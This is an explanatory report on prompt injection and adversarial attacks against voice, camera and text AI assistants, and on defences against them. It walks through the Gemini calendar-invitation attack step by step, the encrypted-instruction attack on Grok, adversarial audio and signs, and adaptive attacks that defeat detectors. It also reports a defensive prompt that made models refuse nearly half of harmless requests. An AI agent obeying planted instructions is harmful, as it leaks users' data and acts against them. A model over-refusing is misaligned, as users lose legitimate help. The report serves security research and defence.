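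Once a speaker wakes, the audio that follows still has to contain a request. These rates also date from 2020, before several of the checks that Apple and Amazon now describe. They are mainly a reminder that owners are used to speakers lighting up for no apparent reason.

Companies have also used inaudible sound for advertising. A television or shop loudspeaker plays a short signal called a beacon, usually between 18 and 20 kilohertz, so that an app can record which advert or shop its user was near. In March 2016, the US Federal Trade Commission warned 12 app developers about beacon software from the company SilverPush. A 2017 study by Arp, Quiring and colleagues found 234 Android apps with code that could listen for such beacons, and found beacons playing in 4 of 35 shops in two European cities.

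Beacons work because the app's developer has included code to detect them, not because they trick a speech recogniser. The user may have granted the app microphone access for some other purpose. Beacons show that near-ultrasound from ordinary loudspeakers reaches phones in public places, and that people can be exposed to it without knowing. An attack on a voice assistant must also get the assistant to treat the signal as a request, which beacons don't have to do.

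### Would anyone know about a criminal attack?

Researchers carried out the attacks with hidden and inaudible commands described so far, on their own devices or those of volunteers. None is a confirmed case of a criminal using such a command against a stranger. The OECD incident database entry *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026) classes AudioHijack as an "AI Incident" involving direct harm, in text the page labels as AI-generated, but the event was a laboratory demonstration.

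A lack of confirmed cases would be weak evidence that nobody has tried these attacks, because they leave few traces. If a song makes a smart speaker unlock a door, the speaker's history may contain a normal unlock request and a few seconds of slightly noisy music. After an attack like AudioHijack, the email log would show that the user's assistant sent a message while the user was talking to it. An investigator would need the altered recording to find out why, and the user may have deleted it or never had a copy.

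Ultrasonic commands could leave better evidence, because the microphone turns them into audible speech that the device may save, but someone has to review the recordings to find it. In 2020, Dubois and colleagues found that Amazon and Google let owners review recordings from their speakers, while the HomePod and Harman Kardon's Cortana speaker did not. An owner who finds a strange command may also blame the television, which is usually the cause.

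If each attack independently has a probability q of becoming a publicly confirmed case, the chance of seeing no confirmed cases after N attacks is (1 − q)ᴺ. Suppose q is one in a thousand, which is only a rough guess. The chance of seeing no confirmed cases would then be 61% after 500 attacks and less than 0.01% after 10,000. A lack of confirmed cases would therefore be evidence against a large criminal campaign, but only weak evidence against a few hundred targeted attacks by stalkers, spies or abusive partners. It would be the strongest evidence against broadcast attacks, which many people experience at once.

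Criminals may also have had little reason to use these attacks. Many of them need equipment close to the victim or access to a model's weights, and an update can make the recordings useless. A phishing email costs almost nothing, reaches people anywhere and can steal a password that works for months. For most of the history of voice assistants, a successful attack gave the attacker control of someone's lights, music and perhaps front door. A thief can gain much more from an assistant that can read email and make payments, so criminals' past behavior is a poor guide to what they will do with current assistants.

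## Is sound more dangerous than text, images and other outside inputs?

An assistant that can read email and make payments can usually also read web pages, calendar entries and notifications, and outsiders can plant instructions in any of them. An attacker has little reason to use a loudspeaker if an email works as well. Sound therefore deserves more distrust than other inputs only if it gives attackers an advantage, such as a higher success rate or a lower risk of discovery.

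### A calendar invitation that opened the windows

In early 2025, the title of a calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini open a window in someone's home. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, describe 14 attack scenarios against Gemini assistants, which they tested on their own accounts. The window attack had four steps:

1. The attacker sends an invitation with a long title. It begins with text that imitates the end of a list of events, so that the rest looks like a new set of instructions. These tell Gemini to open the window when the user says something like "thank you".
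2. The victim asks Gemini about the week's events. Gemini's main model passes the job to a calendar agent, a component that handles only the calendar, and the agent returns the events with their titles.
3. Gemini answers, and the window stays shut.
4. The victim says thanks. The main model calls a different agent, which controls the smart home, and the window opens.

Waiting for the victim to say "thank you" got around one of Google's safeguards. Only the main model could start an agent, so the calendar agent couldn't operate the window. But the main model had to read the calendar agent's output, which included the planted instruction. When the victim said thanks, the main model started the agent that controlled the window, as though the victim had asked for it.

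Nassi and colleagues used similar titles to switch on a boiler and delete appointments. On Android, they had Gemini open Zoom and stream video of the victim to the attacker's meeting.

The attacker needed a laptop, the victim's email address and less than a day of preparation, but no access to the model's weights. Some people set their calendars to show only invitations from known senders, which would stop a stranger but probably not a colleague or a former partner. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) notes that the attack also works only if Gemini retrieves the poisoned event. Nassi and colleagues published videos instead of success rates, so their work doesn't show how often the attack succeeds.

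The researchers told Google in February 2025, and Google responded with more confirmations for sensitive actions, classifiers to detect planted instructions, and stricter handling of links. The researchers had rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high risk or worse, and estimated that such protections could reduce the risks to between very low and medium. However, attackers have other ways to deliver text. *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* (Fadilpašić, June 2026) reported a similar attack on Gemini through Android notifications.

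Nassi and colleagues also rate how easy an attack is, which allows a rough comparison of text with sound. Their rating is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and what the victim has to do. The calendar attack scores 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2, an average of 2.5, which counts as "very likely". An AudioHijack recording aimed at a model with public weights might score 2, 1, 3, 3, 3 and 1, an average of about 2.2. If the weights are secret, the knowledge score falls to 0 and the average to about 1.7.

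But the scale doesn't score distance separately, and because it averages the scores, the low price of a loudspeaker can offset the rarity of an opportunity to use it. A spoken command in a language the owner doesn't understand could also score 2.5, even though the attacker would have to get a loudspeaker into the room.

### Instructions that a filter cannot read

Defenders have an advantage with text because a program can scan it before the model acts on it, but an attack reported in August 2026 gets past such a scan. *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (Arntz, 2026) describes how researchers hid encrypted instructions in material for an assistant, then got the assistant to decrypt them with its own tool for running code. A filter that checks the incoming material finds only scrambled characters. The readable instructions appear later in the tool's output, and the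 assistant may treat them as trustworthy internal information.

In xAI's assistant Grok, an ordinary request to summarize a page was enough to leak the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and conversation history. The user didn't have to click anything and saw no warning. In Gemini, the researchers used the method only to produce content that the model would normally refuse to write. By late August, xAI had not acted on a report it received in June, and Google had made improvements but had not fully fixed the flaw. The researchers withheld some details because the attack still worked, so outsiders cannot easily judge how reliable it is.

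Ultrasonic commands work similarly, since the speech does not exist until the microphone creates it. In both cases, someone who checks the input at the wrong point finds nothing to read or hear, so text is not always easy to inspect.

### Signs, screens and altered pictures

A camera is more like a microphone than an inbox. It takes in whatever is in front of it, and a sign on a wall, unlike an email, doesn't come with a sender's address.

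*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the basic weakness. The researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, classified the apple as an iPod. CLIP could not follow instructions, so the attack only produced a wrong label.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used words on signs to attack models that guide vehicles. A vision-language model converts a camera frame into vectors and processes them alongside its written instructions, so words on a sign can influence its decisions much as a stranger's voice can influence an audio-language model. The researchers used another model to search for effective wording, then adjusted the sign's colour, size and position. They tested the signs in simulated driving and drone tasks and on a small robotic car, which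 followed the attacker's sign in most trials. Signs in languages other than English also worked.

Anyone nearby could read such a sign, but most people would not see "turn left" by a road as an attack on a computer. They are more likely to understand what is happening if they hear a voice tell a phone to unlock a door. The attacker also has to put the sign where the camera will see it, whereas a microphone can pick up a voice from the next room.

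Pictures can hide instructions as well. In the paper that describes their attack on PandaGPT, Bagdasaryan and colleagues also used gradient descent to alter the pixels of images, just as they altered sounds. The device's owner sees an ordinary picture with no text that might arouse suspicion.

Developers have measured one kind of image attack in detail, because many agents now operate computers using images of the screen. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers given 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Anthropic's extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

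The tasks differed as well as the type of input, so the difference between text and pictures doesn't fully explain the gap. But the gap is a good reason not to assume that a model that resists planted instructions in one type of input will resist them in another.

### The same questions for every input

The table compares the main types of outside input. The answers are rough judgements about typical cases, and rare equipment or an unusual setting could change some of them.

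| | Web page | Email or invitation | Phone notification | Image or camera scene | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can place it, and from how far? | Anyone who can publish or comment on the page, from anywhere | Anyone with the address, from anywhere | Anyone who can message the owner through an app, from anywhere | File: anyone who can share it. Sign: someone who can reach the spot | File or broadcast: from anywhere. Loudspeaker: usually from a few metres |
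| Would the owner notice? | Rarely, because pages can hide text | Often, if the owner reads it first | Perhaps, if the owner is looking at the screen | Sign: yes, but it may seem harmless. Altered pixels: rarely | Clear speech: yes, if someone is there. Hidden or ultrasonic command: rarely |
| Can anyone inspect it later? | Yes, unless the page has changed | Yes, until someone deletes it | Only if the phone or app keeps it | File: yes. Scene: only if the device saved it | File: yes, with specialist tools. Room: only if the device saved a recording |
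| Does it carry a sender? | A web address, but often no author | An account, which may be fake or stolen | An app, and usually an account | Not in the picture itself | Not in the sound itself |
| How many people does one item reach? | Everyone whose assistant reads the page | One recipient per copy, but copies cost almost nothing | One person or a group chat | Everyone who opens the file or passes the sign | One room, or the whole audience of a broadcast |
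| What skill does it take? | Writing | Writing | Writing | Sign: writing. Altered pixels: machine learning | Speech: almost none. Hidden command: machine learning or electronics |

Sound reaches the fewest devices per attempt unless it travels in a file or a broadcast. An attacker who sends a million emails, each with a 0.1% chance of success, can expect to hijack 1,000 assistants. To attack phones in a café with speech, the attacker has to go there, and if the attack succeeds 69% of the time and there are 20 suitable phones, they can expect to hijack about 14.

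However, a loudspeaker can reach the devices of people in the café even if they have not opened a message, visited a page or accepted an invitation. These can include bystanders the attacker has never heard of and people who avoid suspicious links. Cameras create a similar exposure, but a phone's microphone may still pick up sound in a pocket, where its camera is blocked.

The sender column also needs a caveat, because a sender's address is useful only if the system checks it before treating the text as a request. Google's calendar software could identify the account that had sent the malicious invitation, but Gemini still acted on the invitation's title.

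### How well current models resist text

The most useful public comparison comes from Gray Swan, a security company that holds contests in which people try to hijack AI agents. It worked with the UK AI Security Institute, the institute's American counterpart and model developers to turn the results into a benchmark. The current version has 1,804 attacks that worked well across different models. In 37 scenarios, the attacks are designed to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leak private data or make an unintended payment.

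In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the safety report that accompanies a new model), Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded against the model 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% within 15. The rate within 15 attempts was 4.8% for the company's Opus 5 and 9.2% for the best rival, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Most other models fell between 24% and 53%. ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a page from a German IT company, gives OpenAI's model a failure rate of 8.5%. This is probably from the same test, since ctsd also puts Opus 5 at 4.8%.

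A model's score depends heavily on the attacks used to test it. In July, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) cited an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 within 15 attempts. The rate more than doubled in the September version of the test, which had 670 more attacks and a somewhat different set-up.

Repeated attempts also raise the failure rate, but by less than they would if the attempts were independent. In the same July results, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of 3.1% on a single attempt. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time. The measured rate was 20.0%, presumably because a model that resists one attack in a scenario tends to resist others in that scenario.

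In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Sol was more vulnerable to instructions planted in outside material than to instructions sent straight to it. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but 97.13% of indirect ones, so indirect attacks succeeded nearly 300 times as often. An attack through a stranger's email or a tampered podcast would be indirect.

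Most of these results come from fixed lists of attacks, and an adaptive attacker can do much better. For Anthropic's coding test, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, then gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1, 57% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker got through at least once in 38 scenarios. When Anthropic added a check for planted instructions in incoming material, the success rate fell to 13%, but the attacker still got through at least once in 36 scenarios.

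Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test because a real attacker would rarely get to practise on the exact target. Without the added check, the attacks succeeded only on requests answered by Opus 4.8, an older model to which the system sends some requests that look related to hacking. None worked on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But a user would suffer the same harm whichever model answered, so the overall success rate is the fairer measure of the system.

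Attacks succeeded less often when the agent operated a computer's graphical interface, where a similar automated attacker succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1. In a browser test, Anthropic combined the check on incoming material with another on the agent's actions, and no attack succeeded in any of 110 scenarios. These attacks had been prepared against an older model, so the test was weaker than one in which the attacker adapts to both checks. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

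### Where are the results for sound?

None of these benchmark results involve audio. Anthropic's tests cover coding, tool use, graphical interfaces and browsers. The safety and robustness chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) have headings for vision, jailbreaks and prompt injection, but none for audio. OpenAI may have tested audio elsewhere, but a buyer can't tell from these headings whether a voice assistant built on the model would ignore a stranger's spoken commands.

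The available success rates for attacks through sound are much higher. AudioHijack averaged 79–96% on open models, and Liu and colleagues' attacks on a preview of Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 69% of the time. Comparing these rates with the 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash doesn't show that sound is many times more dangerous, because the models, tasks and definitions of success all differ. AudioHijack's attackers also had the model's weights, while the Gray Swan benchmark reuses text that people wrote during a contest.

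A fair test would give one model the same tools and plant the same instruction in an email, a screenshot and a recording, with equal effort to adapt each attack. Until developers publish such a test, a reasonable guess is that resistance to instructions planted in text carries over only partly to sound. If a speech recogniser transcribes a planted command, a language model trained to ignore such text may ignore it. That training is less likely to help against an altered waveform that contains no instruction in words.

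### Which differences will last?

Text is currently more practical than sound for attacking most people. An attacker can send it anywhere without loss of quality, needs no equipment near the victim, and can target a closed product without access to its weights. Researchers have also shown text attacks working on finished assistants, including Gemini and Grok. But Nassi and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks of this kind had been rare by 2025, so a lack of confirmed criminal cases does not distinguish sound from text.

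Some of these advantages are permanent. For example, a loudspeaker's signal weakens with distance, unlike a copied email. But the effort needed to prepare hidden audio depends on current methods, and could fall quickly if an attacker published working recordings or a tool for making them. Clear speech in a foreign language already takes little effort to produce.

The strongest lasting reason to distrust sound is that it carries no label showing who sent it. Email providers can authenticate an account, and a company can sign the messages its devices exchange, but nobody can sign the sound in a room. The scene in front of a camera can't be signed either.

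Hidden changes are a lasting problem for sound and images. Text consists of separate characters, so an attacker has to replace one with another, and software can record exactly what the model received. A complete recording of a sound also preserves the attacker's changes, but a person who plays it back may not notice them.

Sound is also harder for people to check. Someone who doubts an email can reread it slowly, search it or show it to a friend, but a sound in a room is gone after one hearing. A device could keep recordings for review, but this would put the privacy of everyone nearby at risk. The limits of human hearing are permanent, but microphones can be designed to resist ultrasound, as the iPhone 6 Plus showed.

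The lack of published audio tests is due entirely to developers' practices, and they could correct it in their next system cards. This lack of testing may matter more as defences against text attacks improve, because an attacker whose emails fail 99 times in 100 has a reason to try the microphone, especially if the developer has put far less effort into protecting it.

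## Can a device filter out or detect hostile sound?

A manufacturer can try to stop hostile sound before it reaches the microphone's electronics, in the recording, or inside the model that interprets the recording. Defences at all three points have done well against known attacks, but much less well against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and plans for it.

### Blocking ultrasound before the amplifier

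A digital filter acts too late to stop an ultrasonic command, because the microphone and amplifier have already turned it into speech. Removing the speech frequencies would remove the owner's voice too. *SUAD* (2025) explains that the low-pass filter already in the microphone keeps only the low-frequency command. The filter therefore discards the evidence that the command arrived as ultrasound.

A filter in front of the amplifier would work better, but it is hard to add one. Ning, Wang and Tang (2025), in *MetaGuardian*, point out that the microphone's circuits usually sit inside a closed chip, and that an external electronic filter would need its own sensor and power supply. They propose a small piece of 3D-printed resin that fits over the microphone opening. It contains cavities that absorb sound near their resonant frequency, which is

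f = v / 4(h + r)

where v is the speed of sound (343 metres a second), h is the depth of the cavity and r is the radius of its neck. To absorb 25 kilohertz, h and r must add up to about 3.4 millimetres. A single cavity covers a band only 1 or 2 kilohertz wide, so a conventional design would need about 13 of them to block everything from 16 to 40 kilohertz. Ning and colleagues placed three cavities 0.1 millimetres apart, close enough to affect one another and cover the whole range. Speech recognisers lose nothing, because their recordings typically stop at 8 kilohertz anyway.

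The resin also blocks lasers, and a coiled passage boosts sound between 2 and 4 kilohertz to disrupt adversarial audio. In controlled tests on nine devices, Ning and colleagues stopped every ultrasonic and adversarial attack they tried within the distances at which those attacks had worked in earlier research. The protection against ultrasound should last, because an attacker can overcome the filter only with more power, and a loudspeaker at high power starts to make the command audible. The protection against adversarial audio looks more fragile, because the passage changes sound in a fixed way. An attacker who bought one could account for that change when searching for a sound that works, just as attackers already account for the echoes of a room.

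Two other proposals leave the microphone unchanged. Zhang and colleagues suggested a circuit that detects speech-like patterns in ultrasound, reconstructs the command and subtracts it from the recording. Ordinary speech would be unaffected because it has no matching ultrasound. *SUAD* describes a device that plays its own ultrasonic jamming signal. The jamming has to work against an attack that starts at any time and uses any ultrasonic frequency, because the device has no advance information about either.

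Software can also look for traces of ultrasound in the finished recording. The microphone's distortion adds a squared copy of the command, which is never negative and rises and falls with the loudness of the voice. This produces very low frequencies that real speech barely contains. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 15 features of recordings, and it correctly sorted seven attacks and seven genuine recordings. But 14 clips of synthetic voices saying "Hey Siri" are too few to show that it would work in a product. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) warns that detectors of this kind give unstable results because microphones differ. Owners usually can't add such software, since the makers of popular smart speakers restrict access to the audio.

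### Removing what people cannot hear

Blocking ultrasound does nothing about a command hidden in a song. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, assumed that attackers would always find some way to fool a speech recogniser, and tried to make sure that people would hear it happening. Their system divides a recording into short slices and narrow frequency bands. It calculates how strong the sound in each band has to be for a person to hear it, and deletes the sound if

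S ≤ H + Φ

where S is the strength of the sound, H is the hearing threshold and Φ is an extra margin in decibels. It also removes everything below 200 hertz and above 7,000. The researchers retrained the Kaldi recogniser on the filtered sound, so that it would stop relying on details people miss.

The earlier masking attack, which hides its changes beneath louder sounds, failed completely against this system. The researchers then gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter and let it account for the filter when searching for changes to the audio. The attacker tried to make the system transcribe 50 speech clips as "send secret financial report".

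| Filter | Successful attacks, out of 50 | Average signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Φ = 0 | 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Φ = 6 | 46 | −4.7 dB |
| Φ = 9 | 27 | −7.1 dB |
| Φ = 12 | 2 | −15.6 dB |
| Φ = 14 | 0 | – |

Removing only what people cannot hear (Φ = 0) prevented no attacks, though it made the attacker's changes somewhat louder. At the stricter settings, those changes carried more power than the speech meant to hide them. But the strictest setting also raised the word error rate on ordinary speech to 7.8%, from 5.6% with the frequency limits alone.

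Attacks hidden in music did better. With Φ = 6, 45 of 50 succeeded, at an average ratio of 16 decibels. Eisenhofer and colleagues caution that music scores higher on this ratio because its loudness varies more, and that the music clips sounded about as distorted as the others.

The filter also does little against changes that are already audible but easy to ignore, such as AudioHijack's imitated echo.

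### Resampling, noise reduction and compression

A device can also alter the whole recording slightly to try to disrupt an attack while keeping speech intelligible. Sadasivan and colleagues tried this on the noise that made Qwen2-Audio write "Hey Qwen", using both the original file and an iPhone recording of it played through a laptop's loudspeaker. The table shows how often the attack still worked.

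| Treatment | Original file | iPhone recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sample rate changed by 20% | 100% | 0% |
| Sample rate changed by 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise reduction at 75% strength | 100% | 100% |
| Noise reduction at full strength | 70% | 0% |
| Neural compression, 1.5 to 12 kilobits a second | 0% | 0% |
| Neural compression, 24 kilobits a second | 50% | 0% |

The recorded version was easier to stop, presumably because the loudspeaker, room and microphone had already damaged it. This helps a smart speaker more than an assistant that accepts uploaded files. Neural compression, in which one network reduces sound to a compact code and another rebuilds it, worked best. But each percentage comes from only ten replies to noise with a single target phrase, so the test is weak evidence about other attacks.

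Sadasivan and colleagues also warn that these treatments work only if the attacker doesn't know about them. In their own experiments, shifting the noise in time stopped it from working unless they had prepared it with time shifts. An attacker could prepare for compression in the same way.

### Comparing two transcripts

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) detects hostile recordings rather than trying to repair them. The system transcribes each recording before and after distorting it, and raises an alarm if the two transcripts differ by more than a set amount. Distortion should barely change the transcript of ordinary speech, but hostile recordings are more fragile. The recogniser transcribed one hostile clip as "browse to evil dot com", but after a distortion it wrote roughly what the speaker had said.

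To get around this, the attacker needs both transcripts to contain the chosen phrase. If g is the distortion, the search now minimises

ℓ(x + d, t) + ℓ(g(x + d), t)

where x is the recording, d the change, t the phrase and ℓ the loss, as in Carlini and Wagner's attack. Some distortions, such as rounding each number in the recording, give the attacker no useful gradient. Hussain and colleagues got past this by applying the real distortion when running the recogniser, then calculating the gradient as if the distortion had left the sound unchanged.

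The table gives the detector's accuracy against Carlini and Wagner's original attack and against the adaptive one. Guessing would give 50%. The last column shows how loud the change was, relative to the recording's peak, when accuracy fell to that level.

| Distortion | Original attack | Adaptive attack, moderate limit on the change | Change that defeated the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the sample rate, then restore it | 100% | 50% | −33 dB |
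| Round the numbers | 98.5% | 50% | −37 dB |
| Filter out some frequencies | 99.5% | 50% | −44 dB |
| Rebuild the sound from a spectrogram | 100% | 95.5% | −15 dB |
| Rebuild the sound from a simple model of speech | 100% | 86% | −17 dB |

With no defence, the attack needed a change of −45 decibels, so filtering, which looked almost perfect against the original attack, barely hindered the adaptive attacker. The two methods that rebuild the sound worked much better. They forced the attacker to make a change whose peak was about a sixth as high as the recording's, which a listener would probably notice. Like Dompteur, these methods make attacks easier to hear, but a determined attacker still succeeds if nobody is listening.

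WaveGuard worked poorly on audio-language models. When Chen and colleagues tested it against AudioHijack, they had to compare the probabilities of the model's next tokens, because a chatbot's reply has no single correct wording. All four distortions they tested scored below 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Chen and colleagues suspect that the distortions do not remove AudioHijack's imitated echo.

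### Checks inside the model

Chen and colleagues also tested defences that use the audio-language model itself. The simplest was to put examples of hijacked and normal conversations in the prompt, with a warning about such attacks. On Voxtral-Mini, this reduced the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points for every kind of misbehaviour except refusing to help and giving the user a phishing link. The researchers had made the attack recordings for a model without the warning and did not adapt them to this defence.

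Next, they asked the model to compare its reply with the user's request and report anything suspicious. This caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal replies. It almost never caught a reply that the audio was empty or a refusal to help, because both look like ordinary failures. It did better when the reply was openly malicious.

In a third check, Chen and colleagues hid some of the audio tokens from the model and measured how much its predictions changed. They could tune the check to miss fewer attacks, but it then raised more false alarms. When they tuned it so that the two error rates were equal, both were between 21% and 36%, depending on how many tokens they hid.

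Monitoring the model's attention worked far better. AudioHijack makes the model give unusual weight to the recording and too little to the user's request, and a simple classifier could recognise this pattern with a precision of 0.98 (98% of the clips it flagged were hostile) and a recall of 0.93 (it caught 93% of the hostile clips). The researchers then changed the attack to draw less attention to the recording. Precision fell to 0.90 and recall to 0.69, so 31% of hostile clips escaped detection instead of 7%, while the attack's success rate dropped by no more than 10 percentage points. This defence also requires access to the model's internal calculations, so a developer who rents a model over the internet usually cannot add it.

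Other recent defences for audio-language models mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, tested two of these defences on ten open models: VoiceShield, a 2026 classifier that screens audio before the model receives it, and a defensive system prompt.

| Defence | Average success of five attacks | Harmless requests refused |
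|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 17.1% |
| VoiceShield | 19.0% | 30.7% |
| Defensive prompt | 7.7% | 46.1% |

The prompt made the models refuse nearly half of the harmless requests, which undermines its apparent advantage as a defence. The refusal rate would probably be lower in everyday use, because the benchmark's harmless requests cover topics similar to its harmful ones. VoiceShield reduced the success rate of the strongest attack only from 45.8% to 44.1%. That attack tried the same request in different languages, accents and emotional tones until one version worked.

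The researchers used general attacks that they had not adapted to either defence, so an adaptive attack might work better. The results also don't show how well either defence would stop a stranger from hijacking someone's assistant. A classifier trained to spot requests for dangerous information might not flag "email my calendar to this address", which is harmless when the owner says it.

### One hostile clip in 100,000

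A detector's error rates matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose an assistant processes 100,000 recordings and one of them is hostile. If the detector performs like the self-check, which caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal replies, it will raise about 4,000 false alarms and have a 28% chance of catching the hostile recording.

If b is the share of recordings that are hostile, c the share of hostile recordings the detector catches and f the share of normal ones it wrongly flags, the probability that an alarm is genuine is

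cb / (cb + f(1 − b))

With these numbers, only about one alarm in 14,000 is genuine. Anyone investigating the alarms would soon stop taking them seriously. For half the alarms to be genuine, the detector could wrongly flag only about three normal recordings in a million.

The attention monitor has the same problem despite its precision of 0.98, because precision depends on how many hostile clips the test includes. If half of the test clips were hostile, a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.93 imply that the monitor flagged about 1.9% of normal clips. At that rate, it would raise about 1,900 false alarms in 100,000 recordings that included one attack. The same calculation for the adaptive attack gives about 7,700 false alarms.

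How much this matters depends on what the device does after an alarm. Blocking the request 4% of the time would be infuriating. Asking the owner to tap a button before the device sends an email would be more tolerable, especially if it asked only when an alarm coincided with a risky action. Attacks are also more likely for some people than for others. If someone is being stalked by a former partner who knows which speaker they own, an alarm is much more likely to be genuine.

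### Defences that failed later

The WaveGuard paper reports the system's failures against an adaptive attacker. Other defences have looked secure until outsiders attacked them. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018) proposed a detector that compares a speech recogniser's transcript of the first part of a recording with the start of its transcript of the whole. With ordinary speech the two should match, because cutting off the end of a sentence doesn't change its beginning. With adversarial audio, the false words may depend on the whole recording, so the two may differ. The paper reported that this detector resisted adaptive attacks, while four simpler defences did not.

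Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, noticed that the attacks in those results sometimes failed even with no limit on how much they could change the recording. An attacker with no limit can replace the recording with a spoken command, so the failures suggested a fault in the attacks rather than a strength of the defence. The team built a new attack that aimed to make the recogniser transcribe the full recording as the chosen phrase, and the first 25%, 50% and 75% of the recording as the matching part of that phrase. It fooled both the recogniser and the detector every time. The typical peak change rose only from 41 to 46, on a scale where the recording can span 65,536 values.

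Tramèr and colleagues got around all 13 defences they studied, most of which were for images. The inventors had already tried adaptive attacks on nearly all of these defences. The reliability of an adaptive test therefore depends on how hard the testers try to break the defence, and inventors may stop looking for weaknesses once their defence appears to work.

The same thing has happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The papers introducing most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. One defence repeats the user's request after any untrusted text so that the model keeps track of it. A fixed set of attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but a search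 that adapted its attacks to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. Of four detectors that screen text for planted instructions, three missed more than 90% of adaptive attacks and the fourth missed 71%.

Tests on known attacks are misleading because they cover only a small sample of what an attacker could try. Even if a developer tunes a detector to recognise every recording in a collection, an attacker can search for one outside it. If the detector returns a score, the attacker can use it to guide the search, as Nasr and colleagues did.

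All 12 of those defences concerned text, so the results are only indirect evidence about sound. Nasr and colleagues found gradient-based attacks unreliable for text, because an attacker has to replace whole words or characters. An attacker can change a recording by tiny amounts, which suits gradient descent well and makes sound easier to attack in this respect. This advantage shrinks if the attacker has to play the recording across a room or cannot obtain the device's model and detector.

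Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as a limited part of a larger defence, because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks. On a smart speaker, a detector might stop a teenager who plays a hostile song downloaded from the internet. It would be less useful against someone who buys the same speaker and practises attacks on it at home.

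## Can a device check who is speaking?

A filter may stop a tampered recording, but it won't stop a visitor from asking a smart speaker to unlock the back door. To prevent that, the device needs to know something about the person talking. The term "voice recognition" is used loosely for four different checks, and the same sound can pass one and fail another: whether the speech is addressed to the device, whether a living person is producing it, whether that person is enrolled, and whether they intend the action that follows.

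| What happens | Addressed to the device? | Living speaker? | Enrolled voice? | Does the owner want the action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner asks for the lights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The owner reads out a friend's message, "Call me tonight" | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A visitor asks the speaker to unlock the door | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| A thief plays a copy of the owner's voice | Yes | No | Often passes | No |
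| The owner asks for a summary of a tampered recording | Yes | Yes | Yes | Wants the summary, but not what the recording triggers |

### Is the speech meant for the device?

An assistant that accepts follow-up requests without a wake word has to work out whether "turn it up a bit" is meant for it or for someone standing by the heating. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *M³V*, a paper from the Chinese car maker NIO, that models for this task often make mistakes when the speech recogniser has mistranscribed the words.

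*Device-Directed Speech Detection for Follow-up Conversations Using Large Language Models* (Rudovic, Dighe and colleagues at Apple, 2024) describes a system that gives a language model the recogniser's eight best guesses at each remark, to allow for mishearing, along with the user's previous request. The researchers used recordings of 1,300 people solving crosswords and similar tasks with an assistant's help. When the system missed 10% of follow-up requests, it wrongly accepted 4.8% of other remarks, and when it missed 5%, it wrongly accepted 16.7%. Without the previous request, it wrongly accepted 8.3% and 25.6%, respectively.

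In *Selective Attention System (SAS)*, Kim, Anjum and colleagues (2026) describe a detector from the company Attention Labs that decides whether speech is meant for the device before any speech recognition. It uses the direction of the sound, the way people talk to machines (louder, slower and at a higher pitch) and the last eight seconds of conversation. In the company's own tests, the audio-only version caught 83% of speech meant for the device and mistook 3.8% of speech between people for speech to the device. The company's example home has 100 stretches of speech an hour, eight of them meant for the device. At those rates, the device would respond correctly about seven times an hour and wrongly three or four times. In a version that apparently also used a camera, the false-trigger rate rose from 2.1% to 7.8% when a television was on.

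Like the check in Siri, these systems guard mainly against accidents. Conversation history may help an attacker who waits. The Attention Labs system lowers the score of doubtful speech while people chat among themselves, but largely stops doing so after someone makes a genuine request, so an attacker could more easily insert a request in the next few seconds.

### Is a living person speaking?

*ASVspoof 2019* (2019), a database for testing defences, covers three kinds of fake speech: replayed recordings, speech synthesised from text, and one person's speech converted into another's voice. All three come out of a loudspeaker when played in a room, so liveness detection can look for signs of the loudspeaker instead of recognising each kind of fake.

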